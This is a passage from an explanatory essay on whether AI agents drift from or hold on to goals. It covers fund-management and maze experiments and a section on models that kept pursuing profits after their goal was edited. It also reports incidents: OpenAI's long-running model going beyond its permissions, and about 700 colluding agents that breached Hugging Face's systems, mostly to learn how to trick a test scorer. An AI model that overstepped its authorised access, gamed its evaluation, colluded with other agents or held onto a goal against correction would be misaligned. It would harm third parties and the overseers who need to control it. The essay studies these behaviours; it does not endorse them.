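All four models drifted. Their scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the system prompt simply told them to maximize profits, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it told them to minimize emissions. They drifted less when the prompt also said that the assigned goal was their "one and only goal". The best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal in the hardest setting for more than 100,000 tokens (chunks of text), which is about the length of a novel.

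Arike and colleagues found evidence that models copied patterns in their input more as the input got longer. This is a plausible weakness for a program that learned by predicting text. If a record shows a fund manager buying one kind of stock 20 times, the most likely next entry is another purchase of the same kind.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. GPT-4o mini, an older model, drifted again, but the newer ones barely drifted over 30 rounds. In a second test, newer models took over a fund after GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a similar experiment set in a hospital emergency room, the size of the earlier record's effect on the models was quite different, so the fund results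 may not apply elsewhere.

Some of the models that took over a fund seemed to know their goal but still didn't pursue it effectively. This drift looks less like a person deciding to give up a goal and more like someone saying she wants to save money while she keeps ordering taxis. We can ask her afterwards, though, whether she had changed her mind.

### Continuing with an old goal

Arike and colleagues also tested whether a temporary goal could become permanent, as Ruth's streak on her language app might. In this version, the prompt told models to pursue the temporary goal until they reached a milestone, then return to their main goal. All four models drifted more from the main goal when they spent longer on the temporary one.

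Menon and colleagues found that newer models usually noticed when it was time to change goals. When they took over from GPT-4o mini after a long first phase, though, many invested new money correctly but failed to sell the old stocks. Reluctance to admit a mistake, which might lead a person to keep such stocks, doesn't explain this failure, because another model had bought them.

Unclear instructions may explain some of these failures. In the simpler takeover test, GPT-5 mini sometimes kept unsuitable stocks when the prompt didn't specify what to do with existing investments. It stopped doing so when instructed to use the whole budget, including the stocks it held.

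Another experiment by Menon and colleagues comes closest to Bostrom's claim that agents will try to keep their goals. Each model pursued profits for 15 rounds. The researchers then edited its system prompt to ask for low emissions instead and watched it for 10 more rounds. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits, although Claude usually switched if it could reason before acting.

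The models that didn't switch may have been holding on to their old goal, or they may have missed the change. The researchers didn't announce it. They only altered a few lines at the top of a very long document, and most of the rest still showed a manager pursuing profits. Menon and colleagues say they can't tell which explanation is right.

Another of their tests makes it less likely that Claude was attached to profits. The system prompt told models to maximize profits, and a user's message immediately afterwards told them to minimize emissions. When run without reasoning, Claude rarely stuck with profits, though a model protecting that goal should have resisted the user as well. This argument is weaker for Qwen, which stuck with profits more often.

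Even a clear refusal to switch would have shown only part of what Bostrom describes. He expects an agent to try to prevent changes to its goals, but these models had no warning and no way to stop the edit.

It is also unclear whether developers should want agents that never drift. Menon and colleagues point out that an agent that resists all pressure to change its goal might also resist correction. Ideally, an agent would ignore an irrelevant email but accept a new goal from someone with the authority to set it.

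### Looking for a goal inside a model

Researchers can infer an agent's goal from its actions, but they could learn more if they could also see it directly. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried both approaches on GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model. They had it move through grid mazes one square at a time towards a marked goal, and compared its moves with the shortest routes.

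The model made more mistakes in larger and more cluttered mazes. Rotating or mirroring a maze made no reliable difference, so the model seems to have responded to the task rather than to a quirk of the layout. When it had to fetch a key to open a door, it reached the goal every time.

The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. In another maze, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key 67% of the time. It may have learned that keys in games are usually worth having.

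Arghal and colleagues trained separate programs to read information from the model's internal activity. These programs could recover a rough map of the maze, including the positions of the model and the goal, as well as plans for several moves ahead. After the model had reasoned about what to do, its activity contained less information about the map and more about the next move.

If a goal is a mental representation of a desired future outcome, the maze study provides good evidence that the model had the representation but less evidence that it had the desire, because someone can know where the exit is without wanting to leave. The model usually moved towards the goal, so it is reasonable to say that it was pursuing the goal, but the researchers had told it to do so.

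The study also didn't test how long the goal lasted. Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues (2026) reviewed earlier research in *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* and concluded that most current systems depend on goals from outside and don't maintain stable goals from one interaction to the next. If so, an agent could be very persistent within a task and still have no goal to return to the next day. Developers can give an agent a written memory, though, which might let it carry a goal from one task to another.

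### Agents that kept going too long

In real use, some agents have persisted when they should have stopped. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work by itself for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying, and sometimes went beyond what it had permission to do. In one case it worked for an hour on a step that earlier models had abandoned.

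OpenAI suspended access to the model, trained it further and added more monitoring before letting a limited number of staff use it again. The company says it hasn't seen any serious cases since, though it had restored access only several weeks before saying so.

OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember helped. This suggests one way an agent could become too persistent without becoming more attached to its goal. Suppose Ruth tells an agent to find her a class but not to spend any money. After ten hours, it might remember the class but forget the limit, and so lose a reason to stop. On PushBench, by contrast, poor memory kept agents from finishing.

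In a more serious incident in July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI went far beyond their authorised scope and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the agents' behaviour and published a report in August, which Greenblatt (2026) summarises in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents had been communicating without permission, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the activity came from a model that the report calls the "highly-persistent internal model".

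The agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked, so the investigators could look at why they joined. The most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Others joined to get solutions to particular tasks. These reasons suggest they were trying to do well on an assigned task, or at least to get the score for it, rather than pursuing a long-held ambition.

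OpenAI described the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. This is consistent with the agents' own reasons, because a high score isn't the same as what the developers wanted the test to measure. Similarly, a student who steals exam answers may care a lot about passing without caring about the subject.

However, according to Greenblatt, some agents deliberately ended their own runs to get information for the others, giving up their own task to help with a larger project. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to do this. These agents may have adopted the group's aim, or they may have been going along with what other agents asked.

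The investigators looked almost entirely at one week and at the agents' behaviour and reasoning. The reasoning an agent writes down may not be the real cause of what it does. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to investigate what "motives" were behind the most serious incidents and how training produced those motives. Until someone does this, it is hard to say whether the agents had learned to care about scores in general, which would be closer to a lasting goal, or only about the score on the current task.

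METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps that were clearly against their users' intentions. The list can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because nobody counts the tasks on which agents stop when they should.

### Whether more capable models persist more

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were all among the leading models of 2025, but in the fishing game they ranged from slightly less stubborn than people to almost unable to switch. So general ability doesn't determine how reluctant a model is to give up a subgoal. The same model can also behave differently depending on how people use it, as Claude did when it could reason before acting.

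More capable models seem better at sticking to a long task under the right conditions. Cai and colleagues gave some agents a general-purpose memory system called Letta instead of the software that tracked their progress. GPT-4.1 mini then completed none of the 36 search tasks, GPT-4.1 completed 44% and GPT-5.4 completed 72%. The stronger models may have been better at using their memory. Without Letta, the pattern was less consistent. In one agent framework, GPT-5.4 completed only 17% of the tasks, while GPT-4.1 completed 31%.

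Clear instructions may also matter more for capable models. In the experiments by Arike and colleagues, a prompt that insisted on a single goal reduced drift by a larger proportion in the two more capable models. These models may have been better at following instructions rather than more determined, and they could still drift a lot with a vague prompt.

OpenAI's long-running model was both more capable than earlier models and more likely to persist when it should have stopped. But OpenAI had designed it for long tasks, so its training may explain its greater persistence better than its general ability does. The Hugging Face incident doesn't settle which matters more. OpenAI says the main model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved, and Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. This might mean that two models of similar size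 differed greatly in how far they would go, but to tell, we would need to know how many agents were running on each.

To separate the effects of ability from those of training, researchers could train several copies of the same model with different rewards for stopping, then test them all on the fishing game and PushBench. If the copies solved problems equally well but stopped at very different times, developers could probably make an agent more capable without also making it harder to stop.
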